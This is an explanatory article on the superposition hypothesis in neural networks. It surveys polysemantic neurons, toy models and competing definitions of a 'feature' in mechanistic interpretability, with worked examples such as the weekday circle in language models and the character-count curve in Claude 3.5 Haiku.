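# Superposition in neural networks: hypothesis or theorem, and what counts as a feature

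## Polysemantic neurons and the idea of superposition

Superposition is the idea that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour by studying its internal parts, proposed it to account for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Parts of the idea are mathematics, and experimenters have produced superposition in small networks built for the purpose. It is harder to say whether the idea describes a trained language model, partly because researchers have never agreed on what a "feature" is.

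### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network computes in layers of hidden units, called neurons, and each neuron outputs a single number for a given input. The list of numbers that a layer produces on one input is its activation vector, h, and the length of the list, m, is the number of dimensions. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have a residual stream, a vector that passes from layer to layer. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything that earlier layers have added, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

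An activation vector is a point in a space with m dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion among the neurons' activations, and a single neuron is the direction in which every other neuron's entry is zero.

The meaning of "feature" is disputed. For now, it can mean a property of the input that has a strength, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", two examples from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and experiments. According to the linear representation hypothesis, activation vectors are approximately sums of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. For two features, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, where h is the activation vector, f₁ and f₂ are the values, and w₁ and w₂ are the directions.

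In a layer with two neurons, the feature "French" could have the direction (1, 0) and "dog" the direction (0, 1). A French text that mentions a dog might have "French" at strength 2 and "dog" at strength 3, which gives the activation vector h = (2, 3). The inner product of h with a feature's direction, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, gives back the feature's strength. For "French", this is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. Any map that reads feature values from an activation vector is a decoder. Both features are sparse, meaning they are nonzero on only a few inputs, since most texts are not in French and most do not mention a dog.

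In this layer each neuron stands for one feature, so anyone could find out what the layer represents by examining its neurons one by one.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it tracks some subtle property that cats and cars share, they synthesised images that excite the neuron strongly. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. They called such neurons polysemantic. A neuron that responds to one thing is monosemantic.

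Polysemantic neurons make it harder to explain a network by its weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them connects 25 pairs of meanings, and nobody can examine those connections separately.

Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. Lawrence Chan's post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for some 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's output. This figure does not count polysemantic neurons directly, because a neuron can also lack a good short explanation if it responds to one thing that is hard to put into words or if GPT-4 guessed badly.

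Inspection by eye can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found that the inputs scoring highest along a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as the inputs that most excite a trained neuron. The poor reputation of language-model neurons is now in dispute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned dictionaries researchers had built to replace them.

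### Three features in two dimensions

The proposed explanation is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, using directions that overlap. If the two-neuron layer gains a third feature, "quotes a price", at least some of the three directions must overlap, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart, the directions could be (1, 0) for "French", (−0.5, 0.87) for "dog" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "price".

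If the French feature has strength 2 and the other two features are inactive, then h = (2, 0), and its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, the error that one active feature causes in the readings of others. A ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these readings into 2, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. So three features fit into two dimensions, provided that only one is active at a time.

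The decoder makes errors when more than one feature is active. If the French feature has strength 2 and the dog feature has strength 3, it returns 0.5 for French and 2 for dog. If all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and h = (0, 0). A text with none of the three features also gives h = (0, 0), so no decoder can tell the two texts apart.

Sparsity makes superposition worthwhile because sparse features rarely interfere with each other. If each feature is active on one text in a hundred, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on one text in ten thousand. Width also helps. A space with n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n. A wide layer could therefore hold many more features than it has neurons, with only slight overlap between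 any two features.

Every feature has to change the activation of at least one neuron. If there are more features than neurons, some neuron must therefore respond to more than one feature, which makes it polysemantic.

### From word senses to packed neurons

The idea of superposition predates its use on polysemantic neurons. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. The word "tie", for example, can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had if every occurrence had been labelled by sense, and described the senses as lying in "linear superposition".

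They proved this for a simple random model of how text is generated. In that model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of its contexts. That average combines the average contexts of the word's individual senses, each weighted by how common the sense is. If two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, their weights are f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and f₂/(f₁ + f₂).

They also tested the claim on real text by merging random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and training new vectors for them. With ten merged pairs, the learned vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted sums, where 1 is a perfect match. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity stayed above 0.7, which is still high in 300 dimensions.

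Recovering a word's senses from its vector was a separate problem, because a single vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore fitted all words at once, building each word's vector from at most five directions in a shared set. About 2,000 directions worked best, far more than the vectors' 300 dimensions. The procedure returned five directions for "tie", which were close to words for clothing, league seasons, scorelines, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last one or two directions for a word were often mistakes, as the one for opera singers was here.

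This work already treats word embeddings as sparse sums of directions, with more directions than dimensions. It differs from the later hypothesis in that the mixture in a word embedding is the same wherever the word appears and reflects how common each sense is in the corpus, while the mixture in a network's activation vector changes with every input.

Olah and colleagues applied the word "superposition" to polysemantic neurons. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Since the network had already formed a pure car neuron, they took this as evidence that the mixing is useful to the network rather than an accident of tangled processing. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later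 layer can still tell which is present, and the network has saved a neuron. The mixing is visible in the circuit, but the explanation that it happens because it saves neurons was their conjecture.

Two years later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed the conjecture into the general superposition hypothesis, that networks store sparse features along almost perpendicular directions and so simulate much larger networks. They also trained small networks and showed that superposition forms in them. Most later work starts from their formulation.

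### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also occur without it, so finding them does not establish superposition. For example, in the earlier two-neuron layer with two features, "French" and "dog", rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves "French" to (0.71, 0.71) and "dog" to (−0.71, 0.71).

| Text | Activation vector before rotation | Activation vector after rotation |
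|---|---|---|
| French (strength 2) | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Mentions a dog (strength 3) | (0, 3) | (−2.12, 2.12) |
| Both | (2, 3) | (−0.71, 3.54) |

After the rotation both neurons respond to both features, so someone studying either neuron alone would call it polysemantic. But there are still only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are still at right angles. Taking the inner product of (−0.71, 3.54) with each direction gives 2 and 3, which recovers both values exactly, with no interference and no need for a ReLU.

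For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions, not neurons. Under their definition, each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The rotated layer fails the overlap condition. Elhage and colleagues made the same distinction, noting that a layer can have no superposition even when every neuron helps represent every input.

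The rotation example matters more in some parts of a network than in others. In the residual stream, nothing singles out the individual entries of the vector, so a rotated arrangement works as well as an aligned one, and there is little reason to expect single entries to mean anything. A layer that applies an activation function to each neuron separately does single out individual neurons, which creates some pressure during training to align features with them. The exact rotation in the table also cannot occur directly after a ReLU, because it requires negative outputs. Two directions whose entries are all zero or positive are perpendicular only if no neuron has a nonzero entry in both.

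Chan lists other ways neurons could become polysemantic in such layers. Training may stop at a solution that performs well but mixes unrelated features for no benefit. Sparsity makes this more likely, because mixing two features that rarely occur together rarely increases the loss, so training does little to separate them. Chan considers this one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. A network may also use one neuron for two features that are correlated in the data, including through correlations that people overlook, such as traces of a particular camera. Chan doubts that correlation explains the most extreme cases in language models, where a neuron responds to things that seem unrelated.

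Sometimes a neuron mixes inputs because the mixture is useful for the computation. For example, a natural way for a small network to multiply two numbers, x and y, is to use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with neurons that approximate the two squares. Chan trained a network with four neurons on this task, and it learned roughly that solution. An observer who varies x and y one at a time will see a neuron that fires when either is large and will call it polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. One could argue, however, that the real features are x + y and x − y, in which case the neurons are monosemantic.

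The remaining routes drop the assumption that features are directions. Researchers at the company Conjecture scaled up the activations of one InceptionV1 layer, which lengthens the activation vector without changing its direction. The network's label for one image changed from "cougar" to "fire screen", which should not happen if direction alone determines which features are present and length determines only their strength. The most extreme examples are networks that memorise arbitrary labels by storing them in the binary digits of their weights and extracting them digit by digit. Theorists have constructed such networks on paper, but they often need weights so large or so small that ordinary training is unlikely to produce them.

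Chan does not demonstrate a case of polysemantic neurons without superposition in a real trained network, and still expects superposition to explain a substantial share of what researchers see. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

The remedy for polysemantic neurons depends on their cause. If features are merely rotated, researchers need to find the rotation of the activation vectors that puts one feature on each axis. If features outnumber dimensions, no such rotation exists, and researchers need a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few dictionary entries, are meant to learn such a dictionary. Chan complains that many proposed solutions to superposition, including most work on "disentangled" representations, assume a handful of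 underlying variables and so address only the rotated case.

### Theorem or hypothesis

Some claims about superposition can be proved mathematically, such as bounds on how many almost perpendicular directions fit into a space or how many sparse values a decoder can recover from a short vector. Whether a trained network stores its features this way is an empirical question. Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their small networks themselves, and they called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses that are "not yet rigorously proven". Assessing superposition therefore requires separating the theorems from the empirical claims that a measurement could refute.

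Measuring superposition requires counting features, and the count depends on how a feature is defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and advised against settling on one too early. They also borrowed an example from neuroscience, in which sixteen items combine four shapes with four colours. Two on-off neurons encode the shape and two encode the colour. If each item is a feature, the layer holds sixteen features in four dimensions. If the features are the shapes and the colours, it holds eight. If each neuron's on-off state is a feature, it holds four, and there is no superposition. The network is the same in all three cases, so it is unclear whether anyone can test the superposition hypothesis on a trained model before researchers agree on what to count.

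## Competing definitions of a feature

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for at least seven kinds of thing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions in activation space and nodes of circuits among them, and attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. Much of the argument since 2024 has been about the days of the week, so they are a good test case for comparing the definitions.

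### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. If the circle were perfect and lay in its own plane, the activation vector would be at (1, 0) for Monday, about 51 degrees further round for Tuesday, and so on to Sunday.

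One description of this plane has seven on-off features, one for each day, in superposition in two dimensions. For a text about Monday, the inner products of the activation vector with the seven directions are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A decoder that subtracts 0.62 from each inner product and applies a ReLU returns zero for every day except Monday, so it can recover all seven values from two numbers as long as only one day is active at a time. If the days are equally common, the best linear decoder explains only a third of the variance in each day's value.

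The other description has a single feature, "day of the week", whose value is a point on the circle. That feature uses both dimensions and no other feature uses either, so there is no superposition.

The two descriptions give the same seven activation vectors, so a researcher needs either a definition of a feature or evidence beyond those seven points to choose between them.

### Any function of the input

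On the most permissive definition, a feature is any function of the input. Theorists find this convenient because theorems about storage and recovery require nothing more specific. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the value of a feature depends only on the text, so features exist whether or not any model represents them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also begin with an arbitrary list of features and a probability distribution over their values, then ask what a decoder can recover.

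Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, but found this too broad to capture what had made features interesting. "Cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features. Under this definition, all four would be features because all four are functions of the input.

The weekday circle has the same problem. There are 126 non-constant on-off functions of the day, including "is it the weekend?" and "is it Tuesday or Friday?". A single linear threshold can read 42 of these from the circle, those that are on for adjacent days. Even if only these 42 counted as features, they would all fit in two dimensions, and under such a generous definition superposition is trivially true of almost any layer.

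### Properties that people can interpret

The obvious way to narrow the definition is to count only functions that mean something to people. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and Prieto and colleagues switch to interpretable properties when they move from abstract features to real data. This restriction suits the field's purpose, which is to explain models in terms people can understand. It also suits the field's methods, because a researcher can test for "written in French" by collecting texts that are and are not in French, but has no comparable way to test for a property that nobody can name.

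Elhage and colleagues objected to requiring that features be interpretable, because a network might use properties that people have not discovered yet. For example, AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, could rely on a chemical structure that no chemist would recognise at first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a small transformer learned modular addition using Fourier transforms, and researchers understood its method only in retrospect. If features must be interpretable, that network gained its features when researchers worked out the method, although its weights had not changed.

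Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of adversarial images, which fool a classifier through changes too small for a person to see. Some researchers interpret these changes as features that the network uses but people can't interpret. Bereska and Gavves expect such cases to become more common as models surpass human abilities.

Requiring features to be interpretable does not settle how many there are either. The human concepts "Monday", "weekend" and "day of the week" can all be read from the same circle, so someone could defend counting one feature, seven or nine.

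### Neurons of a larger network

When writing *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues took a feature to mean a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Their example was the curve detector, which recurs across capable vision models. This definition avoids both earlier problems, because a large network would presumably not dedicate a neuron to "cat plus car" and could well dedicate one to a chemical structure that no human has recognised.

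Defining features as the neurons of a larger network fits the superposition hypothesis, under which a layer in superposition is a noisy simulation of a wider layer. The toy experiments in "Toy Models of Superposition" use the same idea, with the numbers fed to each small network standing for the neurons of an idealised larger one.

They admitted that the definition is "slightly circular". The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by saying that features outnumber neurons, and the definition then identifies features using a network whose neurons are not polysemantic. To know that a network is large enough, a researcher would have to check that each of its neurons stands for one feature, which requires knowing what the features are. Such a network also may not exist, because extra width might lead a network to represent more properties instead of separating the ones it already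 has.

The definition does not determine in advance which features represent the weekdays. A very wide network might have one neuron for each day, or it might have neurons that each respond to two or three neighbouring days, as place cells in a mouse's brain respond to neighbouring positions. The arrangement might also vary with the network's width, and "sufficiently large" does not specify which width to use.

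### Directions in activation space

The linear representation hypothesis leads to a geometric definition, under which features are the properties that directions carry. For d properties ρ₁, …, ρ_d of an input x, Prieto and colleagues write the sum of scaled directions as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d.

The properties themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from their values to the activation vector has to be linear.

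Elhage and colleagues gave several reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a property that lies along a direction in a single step. If an earlier layer stored the property nonlinearly, the network would need further layers to extract it. A neuron that matches a pattern also naturally gives a larger output for a closer match, so its output is already a direction scaled by a value.

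However, the formula does not determine which properties count as features. The seven on-off day features and their seven directions satisfy it exactly, and so do the cosine and sine of the day's angle, each multiplied by one of two perpendicular directions. Both descriptions give the same activation vectors, but the first has seven features in superposition and the second has two features without superposition. Elhage and colleagues noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

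Angles raise a further difficulty, which Park, Choe and Veitch took up in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates their argument. In its last step, a language model summarises the text so far in a vector λ and compares it with a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary. The inner product λ · γ is the word's score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Now take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector γ₀, and replace the vectors by

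g = A(γ − γ₀) and ℓ = A⁻ᵀλ,

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The new score ℓ · g equals λ · γ − λ · γ₀. The second term is the same for every word, so it cancels in the softmax and the model's predictions stay the same. But A can stretch and shear the space, which changes the angles between directions. The model's behaviour therefore does not determine whether two directions are perpendicular.

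Park and colleagues chose A so that concepts that can be varied independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, have perpendicular directions. They called the resulting way of measuring angles the causal inner product. A concept's direction is then a vector that, when added to ℓ, makes the concept more probable in the next word and leaves the probability of every such separate concept z unchanged. The second condition is Pr(z | ℓ + αv) = Pr(z | ℓ), where v is the direction and α is how far ℓ moves along it.

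The choice of A matters for superposition because overlap is part of its definition. If a layer has no more features than dimensions and their directions are linearly independent, some choice of A makes them all perpendicular, removing the overlap. No choice of A can do this when there are more features than dimensions. Having more features than dimensions is therefore stronger evidence of superposition than angles alone. Park and colleagues' definition does not settle the weekday case because it covers only binary concepts, and the day of the week has seven values.

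The linear representation hypothesis now has many versions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch recalls that he set out to learn whether the hypothesis was true but soon began asking what it meant. He counted at least three distinct meanings in the literature.

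### The sparsest or shortest description

All the definitions so far need a list of candidate properties, and someone has to supply it. A definition by economy does not. On this view, the features are the entries of whichever dictionary rebuilds the activation vectors from the fewest active entries at a time. The idea comes from sparse coding, and researchers who train sparse autoencoders rely on it, often without saying so. As Engels and colleagues write it, training such an autoencoder means choosing two matrices, E and D, that minimise

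‖h − D·ReLU(Eh)‖² + λ‖ReLU(Eh)‖₀

summed over many activation vectors h. Here ReLU(Eh) gives the strengths of the latents, and the columns of D are their directions. The first term is the error in rebuilding h, the second counts the active latents, and λ (here just a number) sets the price of each one.

The main attraction of a learned dictionary is that it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines of text. To test whether they needed a dictionary, they first tried to work without one. They made little progress, and later realised that they had been looking for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. They found the right ones by examining the latents of a learned dictionary.

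The sparsest description of the weekday circle uses seven latents, since only one is active at a time, whereas the cosine and sine are nearly always both nonzero. Specifying which day is present takes the same amount of information in either description, but the dictionary with seven latents has to store seven long vectors, while the circle needs only two and a rule for placing the days. The circle therefore gives the shorter description if the length of the dictionary counts. Sparsest and shortest are often treated as the same idea, but here they lead to opposite conclusions about superposition.

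A more common complaint is that the sparsest description is not unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the units found by sparse autoencoders are only one possible decomposition of a model's activity, and concludes that they are underdetermined as mechanisms.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect dictionary. Suppose a researcher had a list of 100 million latents, with an accurate description of when each is active. If the superposition hypothesis fully explained the activation space, the researcher could assign these latents to any set of nearly perpendicular directions and get an equally good space. But in real models, the days of the week are in order around the circle, and a list of sparse latents does not account for that order.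 Adding the directions to the list would reproduce the space without explaining it, as would providing the network's weights.

The post also suggests that sparse autoencoders might succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network's own units. In a space where the distance between two sentences matches their difference in meaning, sentences about boats would form a cluster, and so would sentences about blue things, because the world contains many boats and many blue things. A clustering method would find these groups even though the space was not built from them.

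### Objects that cannot be reduced further

Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, those that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. Engels and colleagues turned this into mathematics. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a vector of one or more numbers to some subset of the inputs, and it is active on that subset. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its numbers split into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

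- The feature is *separable* if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places are roughly like this, and would count as two features.
- The feature is a *mixture* if its distribution consists of two parts that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. Formally, p(a, b) = w·p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p(a, b), where w is between 0 and 1 and δ(b) means that b is zero. "Breed of dog" is a mixture if each breed has a coordinate of its own, since a spaniel has a zero in the poodle coordinate.

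If no rotation and shift produces either condition, the feature is irreducible.

The weekday circle is clearly not separable, because knowing the horizontal position leaves at most two options for the vertical one. Under a literal reading of the mixture condition, however, any seven exact points form a mixture, because a line through two of them is a part with fewer dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore use softened measures. One is the mixture index, the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line (or, in higher dimensions, a flat surface). A line meets a circle in at most two places, so the index for seven evenly spaced days is 2/7, or 29%. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, six of the seven days would have a zero in any given coordinate, and the index would be 6/7. The circle is much further from being a mixture than that arrangement, but the difference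 is one of degree, which Engels and colleagues concede may be subjective.

They used this definition to restate the superposition hypothesis. In their version, an activation vector is a sum of terms Vᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is an irreducible feature with a few dimensions and Vᵢ places it in its own small subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and there are still many more features than the activation space has dimensions. The weekdays then count as one feature, and superposition depends on whether their plane overlaps with the subspaces of other features.

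They searched for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and rebuilding activation vectors from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they recognised circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a score combining the two measures of irreducibility, but many other high-scoring groups had no clear interpretation. The researchers could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method misses them. Apollo Research suspects that the method misses them, since a circle in a plane is about the easiest structure to notice.

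### Do models use the circle?

A circle could be a by-product that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues cite a study by Hanna and colleagues that found a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 with no causal role. To test whether models use the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Seven starting days and seven durations give 49 questions, and the same design for months gives 144.

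| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 also has the circles but does little better than guessing, so having a circle is evidently not enough to do arithmetic with it. The two larger models, however, fail when the same problem is stated as plain modular addition.

The researchers then intervened on the two larger models with a form of activation patching, which replaces part of an activation vector and measures the effect on the output. They first found the five directions along which the vectors for the starting day varied most, and within these they fitted a plane in which the days lay on a circle. They moved the vector's position in that plane from, say, Monday's point to Thursday's, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the questions.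 If the model then answered as though the starting day were Thursday, the circle alone must have carried that information. They did this for every question and every alternative starting day or month, making 294 interventions on weekdays and 1,584 on months.

In the early layers, moving the point on the circle to another day changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation vector with one from a question about that day. Moving the point usually worked better than replacing all five main directions. The effect faded from about layer 15, where the model copies the starting day to the last word of the question and no longer needs it at its original position.

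The plane from the sparse autoencoder also worked. The researchers measured each plane's effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so lower is better. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where they had trained the autoencoder, its plane reached −2.01, slightly worse than the −2.58 of a plane fitted directly to the questions. But when they applied both planes unchanged to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane reached −2.32 and the fitted plane had no effect (0.03). This suggests that the autoencoder had found something more stable than the direct fit had.

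These tests are good evidence that the models use the circle, but weaker evidence that it is a single feature. Moving a point from Monday to Thursday can be described as changing one two-dimensional feature, or as switching off a "Monday" feature and switching on a "Thursday" feature. In another test, the researchers moved the point across the plane, including to positions that no day occupies, and found that Mistral 7B's answer depended on the angle. Seven overlapping directions would produce the same pattern if the model used the nearest one.

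Meaningful space between the days could favour a single feature. Chris Olah suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the representation is probably continuous. Engels and colleagues tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in Mistral 7B. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version lay closer to the next. This is the best evidence for a continuous feature, though it comes from one layer and a visual inspection of the points. A defender of seven features could reply that "very late on Monday" weakly activates "Tuesday".

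### Circles from correlated features

Prieto and colleagues showed how a circle can form when every underlying feature is one-dimensional. They split Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words each chunk contained, treating each word as one on-off feature. They then trained a small network to compress these 10,000 values into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU.

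In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in the compressed space, although no feature in the data was circular. Neighbouring months tend to occur in the same chunks of text, and the circle already appears in the correlations among the twelve month words before any network has processed them. The network used these correlations, because interference between correlated features can help instead of adding error. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so when their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the network read the other correctly.

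In an artificial example with twelve features correlated in a ring, the arrangement of the features depended on the number of dimensions in the network. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it switched to pairs of opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, the circle disappeared and each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

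A circle alone is therefore no evidence of an irreducible two-dimensional feature. The finding also answers part of Apollo Research's objection, because correlations can explain the order around a circle without adding to the list of features. It does not refute Engels and colleagues, whose case also rests on the patching tests and the positions between days. Prieto and colleagues specified the features of their data, so their experiment shows how one-dimensional features can produce a circle but not where the circles in Mistral 7B come from.

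The dispute is hard to settle partly because, as Olah thought, any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. A circle, for example, can encode the day in the angle and the intensity in the distance from the centre. Every angle then defines a ray that behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, although counting each ray as a feature would give the plane infinitely many. For Olah, the question was which description is more natural. His note acknowledged that *Toy Models of Superposition* had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Linear behaviour means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity, and the circle can satisfy both conditions. Olah cared much more about linearity, because most interpretability methods would still work if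 some features were multidimensional, whereas a failure of linearity would send the field "back to the drawing board".

### Curves that count characters

A later case from a production model involves a continuous quantity, so the positions in between are not in doubt. To break lines in fixed-width text, a model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they had rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

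They averaged the residual stream after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Such a curve is a simple manifold, a shape that looks flat up close but can bend through many dimensions. The curve has one intrinsic dimension, the count, but lies mostly in a six-dimensional space.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve's bends are a compromise between saving dimensions and keeping neighbouring counts distinct. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would take only one, but neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. The rippling curve takes a few. Because the count lies on a curve, a successful linear probe can mislead researchers about how the model stores it. A linear map from the residual stream predicts the count almost perfectly,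 with an R² of 0.985, although the model does not store the count along a single line.

A dictionary of 10 million latents divides this curve among ten of them, each responding to a certain range of the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for instance, and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and usually two latents are active at once. Together the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks at the latents' own directions.

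As with the weekdays, interventions showed that the model uses the structure. Removing the six dimensions harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the activation vector's component in those dimensions with the average for a different count, the model switched its prediction of whether the next word would fit on the line.

Here one could count 150 features (the counts), ten (the latents), six (the coordinates) or one (the curve), all in the same six dimensions. Only the first two totals imply superposition. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of one object. They found similar latents in dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests that the latents are not arbitrary. They also write that dictionaries impose a "complexity tax" by breaking a simple structure into many parts and interactions,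 and that a geometric description can reduce it. But they could find that description because they already knew that the model must be counting something. For an abstract concept, nobody may know what shape to look for.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, makes manifolds the basis of the definition. A concept is a space of possible values, such as a line for time or a sphere for places on Earth, and a map φ assigns a point in activation space to each value. A network represents several concepts in superposition if its activation vector is a sum,

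h = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η,

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the values of the concepts and η contains everything else. Modell developed a method for finding the map of a chosen concept and applied it to Llama 2-7b, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. The release dates formed a curve. Moving the residual stream along it shifted the years that the model gave when asked about release dates, so this curve also has a causal role.

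Modell's definition changes the meaning of "superposition". It requires concepts to combine by addition, but it does not require them to overlap or to outnumber the dimensions. Two concepts in perpendicular planes would qualify, even if the space had unused dimensions. So would the weekday circle, as long as the rest of the activation vector is added to it. A layer can therefore have superposition in this sense but not in the sense of Elhage and colleagues. The method also requires the researcher to name the concept in advance, so it cannot be used to count features nobody has thought of.

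### Units with a causal role

The remaining definition treats a feature as a part of the network that plays a distinct role in producing the output, so that changing it changes the behaviour in a predictable way. Barez and colleagues combine this with interpretability, saying that if a feature corresponds to a concept, strengthening or suppressing it should influence the behaviour associated with that concept. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, what the various things called features have in common is that researchers can intervene on them.

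The most developed version is causal abstraction, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes as a way of relating high-level and low-level descriptions of a network. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain a behaviour and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. For the weekday questions, the algorithm could add a variable for the starting day to a variable for the duration, modulo seven. The researcher then replaces the value of one part of the network with its value from another input, and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm keep giving the same output, that part of the network plays the role of the variable assigned to it.

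Other researchers look for the units in the weights instead of the activation vectors. Shi and colleagues review methods that split a network's trained weights into components. Each component performs a computation, such as moving a day around the circle, and need not correspond to any single direction.

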